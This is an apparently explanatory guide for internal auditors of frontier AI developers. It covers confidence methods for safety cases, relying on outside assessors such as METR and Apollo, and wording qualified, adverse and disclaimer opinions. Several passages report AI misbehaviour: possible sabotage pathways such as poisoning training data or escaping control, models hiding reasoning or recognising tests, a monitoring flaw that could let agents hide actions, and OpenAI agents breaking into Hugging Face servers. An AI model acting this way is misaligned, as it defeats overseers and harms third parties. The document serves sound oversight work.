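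Bloomfield and Rushby call one of Graydon and Holloway's objections contrived. The objection is that averaging two claims at 95 and 50 per cent gives 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that claims usually divide naturally, and that a tenth of the evidence would justify less confidence than the whole. This may be true of a batch of software tests, but it is less convincing for an audit plan, where the chief audit executive has real freedom to decide where one unit ends and the next begins. Answering counterexamples also does not show that different assessors would reach similar results or that high scores predict fewer accidents, which is what Graydon and Holloway mainly asked for.

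### Confidence in AI safety cases

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the earlier Assurance 2.0 formulas to an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They examined one small part of the argument, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The seven days allowed one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model.

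With illustrative probabilities for each step, the cautious formula, which adds up the doubts, gave zero confidence in the claim, while multiplying the probabilities gave about 20 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent by either method would have required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the fragment's seven components. A full safety case has many more components, and Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such high figures for judgements about future events.

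Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and concluded that multiplication was exactly right for it, because each step depends on the one before. The number therefore stayed low, but the better theory explained why.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the input probabilities less subjective. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates over several rounds, but replaced the experts with large language models. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and can make the reasoning more transparent. Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that reproducible estimates can still be wrong, since a technique that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable.

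Some doubts may be impossible to quantify. Evaluators cannot test a model against a type of attack nobody has thought of, so a safety case may rely on monitoring to catch it after release. But nobody can be sure that monitoring will detect an unknown attack, and Barrett and colleagues found it hard to see how experts could estimate the remaining risk. They suggest emphasising resilience more, so that the safety case depends less on predicting every danger.

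They still thought the exercise worthwhile, because looking for probabilities made them examine the argument more closely. They recommend that people outside the company try to find flaws in its safety case. They also recommend that developers prioritise doubts by how much each could weaken the argument, how likely it is to be justified and how much work it would take to resolve.

Researchers have still not settled on one method. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) lists Bayesian methods, belief functions and several others as current approaches, alongside qualitative methods that rely on expert judgement. It proposes using subjective logic to update confidence while a system is running. Like belief functions, subjective logic separates disbelief from uncertainty. An auditor who used any of these methods in 2026 would have to justify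 the choice of method as well as the result.

### What an auditor can use now

The evidence does not support putting a percentage on an overall opinion. A board told that safety management is "83 per cent likely to be adequate" would probably trust the number more than the judgements behind it justify. Several of the calculations are still useful in the auditors' working papers, where colleagues can challenge the assumptions.

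The simplest method is to add up the chances of error. Suppose the chief audit executive plans a favourable opinion that depends on seven conclusions, and estimates a 5 per cent chance of error in each. The chance that at least one is wrong could then be as high as 35 per cent, which is a warning to do more work. This method doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and the auditors can easily see which conclusions add most to the total.

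For each major risk, the auditors can also trace the controls in order and calculate how likely a shared fault would have to be to change the opinion. Suppose the board had decided that no more than 5 per cent of misuse attempts should get through. With the original figures for the three controls, the company would exceed that limit if the chance of a fault disabling all of them was above about 2.3 per cent. The auditors don't need to know the exact chance to decide whether they have good enough evidence that it is lower. If they have never looked for a shared fault, they don't have that evidence.

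The auditors can use the three categories from belief functions without the arithmetic. Beside each conclusion, they would record the evidence for it, the evidence against it and what they could not find out. Unit C would have strong evidence that monitoring fails. Unit G would have no evidence recorded for or against, so nobody could later mistake its result for an average one.

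## Relying on other assurers and disclosing it

The example developer's auditors rated model-weight security (unit F) satisfactory, mostly on evidence from an accounting firm with a security practice. The firm had tested the developer's access controls and delivered its report in June. The auditors relied on it, meaning they used the firm's work instead of repeating all of it. Internal auditors have long done this to save time and spare managers a second round of questions. PwC's *A chance to reframe Internal Audit* quotes a 2011 IIA guide that also recommends it as a way to free audit staff for high-risk work. AI developers have a further reason to do it, because few internal auditors could test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, while a small number of outside specialists can.

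### Deciding whether to rely

Standard 9.5 of the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work. An executive who relies on it must document the reasons and remains responsible for the conclusions. The accompanying guide, the IIA's *Coordination and Reliance* (2025), comes with tools for coordinating and for deciding whether to rely. IIA Netherlands' *New Global Guidance* lists these tools as assurance mapping and reliance assessment.

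An assurance map is a table of who has already tested what, and how much assurance each provider offers. At the example developer, it might show that three outside organisations tested the models' hacking abilities last year and that none looked at incident response. The auditors can then do less of their own work on hacking abilities and spend the time on incident response.

Next, they decide whether each piece of outside work is good enough to use. The first five tests below follow the IIA's approach. Work at an AI developer also needs tests of date and access, because a model may change soon after the work ends, and even an excellent assessor learns little without access to the important systems. The answers for unit F are invented.

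| Test | What the auditors ask | Unit F |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Have the people who did the work done similar work before? | Yes for cloud security, no for AI models |
| Independence | Who pays the assurer, and what else does it sell to the company? | The company pays; the firm sells it nothing else |
| Scope | Which systems and risks did the assurer examine? | Outside intruders, but not staff or the cloud provider |
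| Method | Would the tests have revealed a serious failure? | 80 tests of access controls, but no simulated attack |
| Evidence | Did the assurer observe the controls or accept the company's word? | It observed 74 and accepted screenshots for six |
| Date | Which period did the work cover? | January to May |
| Access | What did the company withhold? | Nothing the firm asked for |

A poor answer does not always prevent the auditors from relying on the firm's work. They can use it for the risk of outside intruders and treat staff access as untested.

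IIA-Australia's *Factsheet* (2025) describes a lighter approach, in which internal audit confirms that assurance by managers or by risk and compliance teams is working, instead of auditing the activity itself. This suits routine matters such as expense claims. It would be a poor choice for capability evaluation, where the people checking the work may not be independent of the people who want the model released.

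The third step is to repeat some of the firm's tests. If the firm had made mistakes in eight of its 80 tests, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 91 per cent of the time. If it had made only one mistake, the chance would be 25 per cent. Repeating a sample of tests is therefore likely to expose careless work but will probably miss a single serious error. The auditors can improve their chances by repeating all six tests that used screenshots and choosing the other 14 at random. Repeating the firm's tests also won't reveal problems in systems it never examined.

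### Who answers for the work

Financial auditors have detailed rules on who is responsible when several parties contribute to one opinion. The IAASB issued the first three standards below, and the PCAOB issued the fourth.

| Standard | Whose work the auditor uses | Who is responsible | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA 600 | Auditors of subsidiaries or other parts of a group | The group auditor | Direct, supervise and review their work |
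| ISA 610 | The company's own internal auditors | The external auditor alone | Assess their objectivity, competence and discipline, and repeat some of the work |
| ISA 620 | A specialist, such as a property valuer | The auditor alone | Assess the specialist's competence and objectivity, and the methods and data |
| AS 1206 | Another accounting firm | Each firm for its own part | Disclose the division and the size of the other firm's part |

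The first three standards leave the signing auditor with full responsibility. ISA 600 and ISA 620 forbid the auditor to mention the other party in a clean report unless the law requires it, because readers might think the two share responsibility. Standard 11.3 instead requires internal auditors to disclose reliance on others, but they remain responsible, as they did under the former standards that ACCA comments on.

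A chief audit executive who depends on machine learning specialists would find it hard to divide responsibility with them under AS 1206. The opinion would have to state that one organisation answers for the model tests and internal audit answers for the rest. Financial auditors express the other firm's part as a share of assets or revenue. Safety has no such measure, although the shares of risk that the board approved in January could serve as a rough substitute. The larger difficulty is that the other firm has to issue its own audit report and take responsibility for it. An organisation that tests a model for a few weeks and publishes its observations has not accepted that role, so nobody would be answerable for that part of the opinion.

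ISA 620, the standard on using the work of an auditor's expert, is the better guide. Auditors who use a property valuer don't need to know how to value the building themselves, but they must understand enough to judge whether the valuer's assumptions are reasonable and the data are sound. A chief audit executive would need at least one colleague who can judge a model evaluation in the same way.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

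The report on unit F is a SOC 2 report, a format that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created for companies that handle other organisations' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Every SOC 2 report addresses security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company also describes the system that the report covers. If it describes only the service it sells to business customers, the report may not cover the research computers that hold unreleased models.

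Most technology companies depend on subcontractors, and the report can treat them in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests the subcontractor's relevant controls along with the company's. Under the carve-out method, the report names the subcontractor's services and lists the controls the company expects it to have, but the auditor doesn't test them.

Suppose the example developer keeps its model weights in a cloud provider's data centres and its report carves out the provider. The firm has tested whether the developer's engineers set up their accounts correctly, but not whether the provider's technicians could copy a disk. The provider probably has its own SOC 2 report, which may in turn carve out the company that guards the buildings. To cover the whole route to the weights, auditors have to collect each report in the chain, check that the periods overlap, and look for controls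 that each company assumes another operates.

The dates leave another gap, because the firm tested controls from January to May but the overall opinion covers the calendar year. Companies often fill such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed since the report. Because the letter is management's own claim, the auditors would learn more by retesting a few of the most important controls in December.

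A company can also hold a certificate that its management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certification body does a smaller check every year and a full renewal after three years. The certificate supports a conclusion on management processes but not on the classifiers. It applies only to the activities in its scope statement, so the auditors should read that statement first.

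For unit F, the example developer's auditors could disclose their reliance in two sentences:

> Our conclusion on model-weight security relies on an accounting firm's report, which the company paid for. The report covers controls against outside intruders from January to May 2026. In July we repeated 20 of the firm's 80 tests and got the same results, and we take responsibility for the conclusion. Neither we nor the firm tested access by staff, the cloud provider's own controls, or any control after July.

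From the first sentence, the board learns whose evidence it is, who paid for it and how far the auditors checked it. The second limits "satisfactory" to what the work covered. A vaguer disclosure, such as "we considered the work of other assurance providers", would satisfy the wording of Standard 11.3, but the directors couldn't tell from it that half the year went untested.

### Tests by outside organisations

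AI developers also use outside organisations to test their models. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) as assessors that provide "an additional layer of validation for key risks". These assessors specialise in different dangers.

| Assessor | What its tests mainly cover | What they leave open |
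|---|---|---|
| METR | How long and complex a task a model can complete without help | Biological misuse, theft of weights, release decisions |
| Apollo Research | Whether a model deceives people or works against its developer | Misuse by people, incident response |
| Irregular | Whether a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks | Other dangers, and what managers do with the results |
| Government institutes | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards, in areas such as cyber and biology | Whether the company follows its own framework |

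Nearly all of this evidence covers the example developer's units A (capability evaluation) and B (classifiers). An assurance map would show many assessors for those units and almost none for release decisions or staff reporting channels. A developer could truthfully list five respected outside testers and still have no outside evidence on how it is governed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

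METR has also reviewed whole safety arguments, which is closer to what an auditor does. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released it with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

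METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, starting on August 20. It covered sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 along nine pathways, such as poisoning the training data of future models or escaping Anthropic's control. METR did not look at misuse by customers or theft by human spies, so the review could support only part of an overall opinion on Anthropic.

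Anthropic gave METR material that the public did not see: the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic also filled in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability.

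METR had to take several things on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also reported, as Anthropic's statement, that no whistleblower had reported a breach of the company's policy related to sabotage. To check Anthropic's answers to the checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

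One checklist answer shows why such checks matter. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down but still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

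Nothing suggests that Anthropic gave the first answer in bad faith, but a company can answer an assessor honestly and still be wrong about its own systems. METR corrected this answer because it asked a second question, and an auditor relying on the review would want to know how many of the other answers METR followed up on.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low. It fully agreed with the assessment of each of the nine pathways. It only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims behind them: that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything down, and might recognise a test without reasoning about it. It also found that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of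 sabotaging safety research. METR considered these three issues significant but not serious enough to change the conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then fixed many of them, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor issues. Financial auditors similarly ask clients to correct errors before the accounts are published. But a chief audit executive would also want the longer list, because the errors a company makes before anyone checks are evidence about its process. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

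### The reviews of 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses a draft about Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic shared on March 3, and a companion review assesses the February 11 version. METR (2026) expected the next public version to resemble the March draft in content, though perhaps not in exact wording, and promised to update its review if any change materially affected its opinions. An auditor who wants to rely on the March review therefore has to compare the draft with what Anthropic eventually published.

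The same thing happened in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of changes that Anthropic had not yet made. METR criticised the survey evidence because its earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get. It also objected that the argument overlooked a middle case, in which AI greatly speeds up research before automating all of it. The review covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models and does not apply to the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview. A board that remembered only that METR reviewed Anthropic's automation risks in May could easily apply the review to the wrong model.

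METR has tried other arrangements too. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from several developers' internal use of AI, but states that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". From July 21 to August 11, METR and another safety research group, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had deep access to internal code and documents, always with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

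OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An internal auditor at OpenAI could rely on the review as evidence that the vulnerabilities existed, but would need a new test to show that they are gone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In October 2025, a director at Anthropic could have counted three favourable documents: the company's risk report, the internal review and METR's review. All three depended heavily on tests that Anthropic had designed and run, so all three could have been wrong if those tests had missed a dangerous tendency.

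Suppose a developer's test data have a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, and every reviewer who uses misleading data reaches the wrong conclusion. If the data are sound, each of two reviewers still has an independent 5 per cent chance of error. Each reviewer is therefore wrong 14.5 per cent of the time. A board that treated the reviews as independent would multiply the two reviewers' error rates and expect both to be wrong in only about 2 per cent of cases. The correct figure is about 10.2 per cent, roughly five times as high, and adding more reviewers of the same data could not bring it below 10 per cent.

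To avoid double counting, auditors can trace each conclusion to the original test and enter that test once in their working papers, however many assurers cite it. Counted this way, METR's review adds some new evidence, but less than its length suggests. METR had earlier measured how long a task Anthropic's models could complete, had permission to ask Apollo Research about its observations from testing an early version of Opus 4, and interviewed one employee. It also criticized the reasoning, which is valuable even when the data come from the developer.

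The distinction also matters for other developers. OpenAI's outside assessments include "methodology reviews", in which outsiders judge how the company evaluates and interprets risk. These reviewers can expose a bad method, but they can't corroborate the company's results because they haven't produced any of their own.

### Who pays, and who has the time

Money is the most obvious threat to an assessor's independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it benefits from free use of their products and from working with unreleased models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees. The Straits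 Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Some personal ties between auditors and developers are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who co-developed Assurance 2.0, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. An auditor can still ask which team members have a partner or a former manager at the company, and keep those people away from the judgements that matter most.

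Outside evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release, but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its evaluation and disclosed the shortfall, and an auditor needs that information for the tests of scope and access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

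Even a large investigation may involve few investigators. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents left a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, and Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) counts six days on site in total. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators themselves acknowledged this weakness. An auditor who relied on their report would do well to repeat some of the AI analysis by hand.

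### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company says the breach went beyond what the three described in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It has not publicly explained what the further breach was.

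thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the researchers believe the company fired them for advocating safety and that its stated reasons were a pretext. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* gives more of their account, citing the Associated Press. Korbak wrote that the company's stated reason concerned his communication with METR, that this communication was part of his job, and that nobody gave him details. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

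Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Companies need to protect secrets, and employees aren't entitled to send an assessor whatever they like just because it is independent. But whichever account is right, an engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with METR may answer the next assessor's questions more cautiously. An auditor relying on interviews held at OpenAI that autumn should find out whether the staff had written permission to speak and whether a manager was in the room.

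### Assessors inside the companies

By then, both companies had promised to let assessors work inside them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on September 12, 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access."

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives Accenture's evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models in training, follow release decisions, speak directly to staff and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Many details were still open, and Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

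This scope would be more useful for an overall opinion than any number of model tests. The weak point is Accenture's independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, although it wants pooled or government funding in the long term, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies. According to NPR, the two companies' announcements did not address this. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would struggle to meet. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds.

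OpenAI published its terms on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes their tasks in detail.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; free discussion only with employees OpenAI has approved |
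| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and documents |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such an explanation would help any auditor apply the tests of scope and access. Goodfire's task looks more like advice than assurance, because it is meant to help OpenAI improve its models. According to thezvi, OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Even if Goodfire's findings are excellent, an auditor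 should not count them as an independent check.

Critics objected that this gives assessors less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

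The limits on Slack and staff contact matter most for work that nobody has yet agreed to do. An assessor can examine one training run using records and test results, but would need access to Slack messages and staff to learn whether managers had overruled a safety team. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so a chief audit executive there would have to send in internal auditors to find out.

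## Stating limitations and giving reasons for an unfavourable opinion

The example developer's auditors found that monitoring after release (unit C) does not work, and management refused to let them examine how staff use unreleased models (unit G). Either result would prevent a clean opinion, but the board has to respond to them differently. It needs to have the controls in unit C repaired. In unit G, where the controls may be excellent, it first needs to get the auditors access. A report that mentions only "weaknesses in two areas" could lead directors to spend money on controls that already work, or to believe that the auditors had examined unit G.

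### Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers

Financial auditors have separate opinions for these two problems. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, applies when an auditor cannot give a clean opinion on a company's accounts. The auditor decides whether the reason is a material misstatement or a lack of evidence to rule one out, and then judges whether the effects are pervasive.

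| Reason | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Effects are pervasive if, in the auditor's judgement, they extend beyond particular items, affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that readers need to understand the accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish regulator's version of the standard, contains the same definition.

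Suppose a retailer has 40 shops. If one shop overstated its stock by a material amount, the auditor would give a qualified opinion, with that stock as the exception. If the retailer left most of its debts out of its accounts, the auditor would give an adverse opinion. A flood that destroyed one shop's records might also lead to a qualified opinion, but if it destroyed the sales records of all 40, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion.

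The wording of an audit opinion shows which problem the auditor had. In a qualified opinion, the auditor writes "except for the effects of" after finding a misstatement and "except for the possible effects of" when evidence was missing. In a disclaimer for lack of evidence, auditors cannot write that they audited the accounts, only that the company engaged them to do so.

ISA 705 also lets auditors decline to give an opinion in "extremely rare" cases where they have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but cannot form an opinion because the uncertainties might interact. Such cases could be less rare at an AI developer. For example, auditors might be unsure whether a model recognises tests, whether it can hide its reasoning and whether monitoring would catch it if it did both. But some uncertainties are likely to interact like this in any audit of frontier AI, so a chief audit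 executive who used this clause freely would never have to give an opinion.

### Where units C and G belong

For safety management, a reasonable substitute for the "pervasive" test is whether the problem could change the answer to the board's question. The faults in unit C meet that test because they put the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack above the board's limit.

The faults also extend well beyond one unit, weakening protection against catastrophic cyberattacks and against help with weapons of mass destruction. These two risks make up almost half the total score in Gomez and colleagues' sample risk register. In ISA 705's terms, unit C warrants an adverse opinion, which corresponds to "unsatisfactory" on the example developer's scale.

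Unit G belongs in the row for missing evidence. ISA 705 lists three sources of such gaps: circumstances outside the company's control, the nature or timing of the auditor's work, and limits that management imposes. For the last of these, it prescribes a sequence:

1. The auditor asks management to remove the limit.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence.
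3. If that fails and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion.
4. If they could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit where this is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaims. Before withdrawing, the auditor tells the board about any misstatements that would have led to a modified opinion.

If another procedure produces enough evidence, there is no limitation to report. The example developer's auditors asked the cloud provider for records showing who had run the unreleased models, but the provider would not release them without management's consent. Because the auditors are employees, they can't withdraw as an outside firm could, and resigning would leave the board knowing less. They can therefore only report that the evidence is missing.

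How far the gap affects the overall opinion depends on the other results.

| What the auditors know about the other major risks | What unit G could be hiding | Overall opinion |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is above the board's limit | Anything | Unfavourable, with the gap disclosed |
| All are within their limits | A failure too small to put a major risk above its limit | Qualified |
| All are within their limits | A failure that could put a major risk above its limit or make evidence from other units unreliable | Disclaimer |

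The example developer is in the top row because no evidence from unit G could bring the cyberattack risk back within its limit. If monitoring and incident response had worked and every other major risk had been within its limit, the chief audit executive should have given no overall opinion. Staff misuse of unreleased models is a major risk, and those models may also help to run the capability evaluations in unit A. An opinion of "satisfactory except for unit G" would suggest that the damage could not spread beyond that unit.

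A disclaimer means that the auditor lacks the evidence to form an opinion, so it does not belong on the grading scale between "needs improvement" and "unsatisfactory". A board that approves a three-grade scale at the start of the year should also approve "no opinion" as a separate outcome. Otherwise, the chief audit executive will be under pressure at the end of the year to record missing evidence as a middling result.

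The chief audit executive should also report the refusal as a finding about governance, because a board that cannot get its own auditors into a unit does not fully control the company. The refusal doesn't prove that the controls in unit G are weak, since management may have an honest worry about secrets.

Under ISA 705, an auditor who gives an adverse opinion must still describe any other problems that would have led to a modified opinion, so the report has to include the gap on unit G even though unit C already determines the result. The same report also may not give a clean opinion on one part of the accounts alongside an adverse opinion or disclaimer on the whole. Internal auditors are not bound by this rule, and the board needs the unit ratings to see what to repair. But the chief audit executive could put those ratings in an annex, so that nobody can quote "release decisions: satisfactory"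 from the opinion itself.

### Wording a limitation

For each limitation, the report should state what the auditors did not examine, for which period, why, and which conclusion this weakens. If somebody refused access, the report should give that person's role, the date and the reason offered. It should also say what the auditors tried instead, since readers may otherwise wonder whether they gave up too easily.

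Here is a limitation that does little of this:

> Limitations inherent in complex AI systems affected our work. We relied on information from management and may not have identified all risks.

Every word may be true, but it would be equally true of an excellent audit and a careless one. If the same report rated the company "satisfactory", almost nothing could prove the rating wrong, because any later disaster would fall under "may not have identified all risks". A useful version for unit G would be:

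We did not examine who used unreleased models in 2026 or what they used them for. The chief technology officer refused us access on August 12, citing trade secrets, and the chief executive upheld the refusal on September 3. The cloud provider would not release its records without the company's consent. We therefore give no conclusion on whether staff could misuse these models.

This wording lets a director act, for example by asking the chief executive why an employee who signed a confidentiality agreement can't be trusted with the records. If the auditors could copy a limitation unchanged into next year's report on another company, it is probably too broad.

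Some general caveats are legitimate, such as one sentence reminding readers that reasonable assurance is not certainty. A general caveat becomes a problem when it hides a specific gap. For example, "We relied on information from management" might mean that the auditors accepted an organisation chart, or the company's word that its classifiers work.

The period covered needs to be stated just as precisely. METR put its assessment window, February 16 to March 16, 2026, at the top of its report on several developers' internal use of AI, so a reader can see at once that the report doesn't cover April. An overall opinion for a calendar year is harder to label honestly because its evidence comes from different months. The example developer's auditors tested classifiers in March and staff reporting channels in December, and readers can't tell that from the label "2026". A list of each unit with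 the dates tested would take up half a page.

Exclusions that everyone agreed to in January belong in the statement of scope, because nobody prevented the auditors from doing that work. If the board had decided to leave out a small subsidiary, the report would name it there and give the board's reason. Listing the subsidiary beside unit G would make a refusal look like routine planning.

### Reasons for an unfavourable opinion

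A chief audit executive who follows the IIA's old rule on giving reasons for an unfavourable opinion should cover five points, illustrated here with invented details for the logging fault in unit C.

| Point | Logging fault in unit C |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The framework requires staff to log all customer traffic so that the monitoring team can search it for misuse |
| Evidence | Auditors sent 200 harmless test requests from business accounts in May, and 118 left no record; in December, 109 of another 200 left none |
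| Cause | In February, engineers reduced logging to speed up responses, and nobody asked the monitoring team |
| Consequence | Misuse in the missing traffic raises no alert, and investigators cannot reconstruct it later |
| Why strengths elsewhere do not offset it | The classifiers passed their audit, but monitoring is there to catch what they miss |

The criterion matters because the same conduct can meet one commitment and fall short of another. In November 2026, OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi finds this plausible but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access, which OpenAI did not mention in its announcement. An auditor who reported that "OpenAI has not kept its commitments on outside assessment" would therefore have to specify which commitment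 it had not kept.

If the auditor doesn't explain what caused a problem, managers may fix only the symptom. The example developer could restore full logging in a day, and another team could switch it off again the next month. If the auditor explains that engineers changed this safety control without asking the monitoring team, which depended on it, the board can require that team's consent for such changes.

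Auditors can most easily exaggerate the consequence. The example developer's auditors have not found a cyberattack, and they should say so plainly, adding that this gives little assurance because an attack could have been in the traffic that nobody logged. ISA 705 requires financial auditors to quantify the effect of a misstated amount, or to state that they cannot. A safety auditor could likewise state that the effect cannot be quantified.

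The fifth point answers the objection managers are most likely to raise. Four of the company's seven audited units were satisfactory, and their managers will reasonably ask why one bad unit outweighs them. The reply has to explain how the controls depend on each other, because repeating that the finding was rated "high" would not persuade anyone who disputes the rating scale.

### A specimen opinion

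In the opinion for the example developer, the auditor could explain that the second fault in unit C, the slow review of alerts, concerns adequacy because the framework never set a deadline.

> Our overall opinion for 2026 is **unsatisfactory**. The board asked whether the safety framework was adequate to keep risks within its limits, and whether staff followed it. The framework was not adequate, and staff did not fully follow it. Staff must log all customer traffic, but in February engineers reduced logging for business accounts to speed up responses, and the logs missed over half of our test requests in May and December. The framework sets no deadline for reviewing alerts, and half of them waited over four days. An outsider could prepare a catastrophic cyberattack with our model before anyone noticed. We cannot reliably quantify this risk. The classifiers worked, but monitoring must catch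 what they miss. We audited seven of eight units and give no conclusion on the eighth, because in August management refused us access to records on internal use of unreleased models, citing trade secrets. Access to those records could not have improved this rating. On model-weight security, we relied partly on an accounting firm's report (see annex).

A director can read this in a minute and learn who asked the question, what the answer is and which facts led to it. The sentence about access stops management from claiming that the rating was unfavourable only because the auditors lacked information, and it stops the auditors from implying that they know something bad about unit G.

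The specimen leaves out the faults in capability evaluation and incident response, which also lie on the cyberattack pathway. Those faults belong in the annex with the unit ratings. If the opinion listed every finding, the board could again overlook the ones that determined the result.
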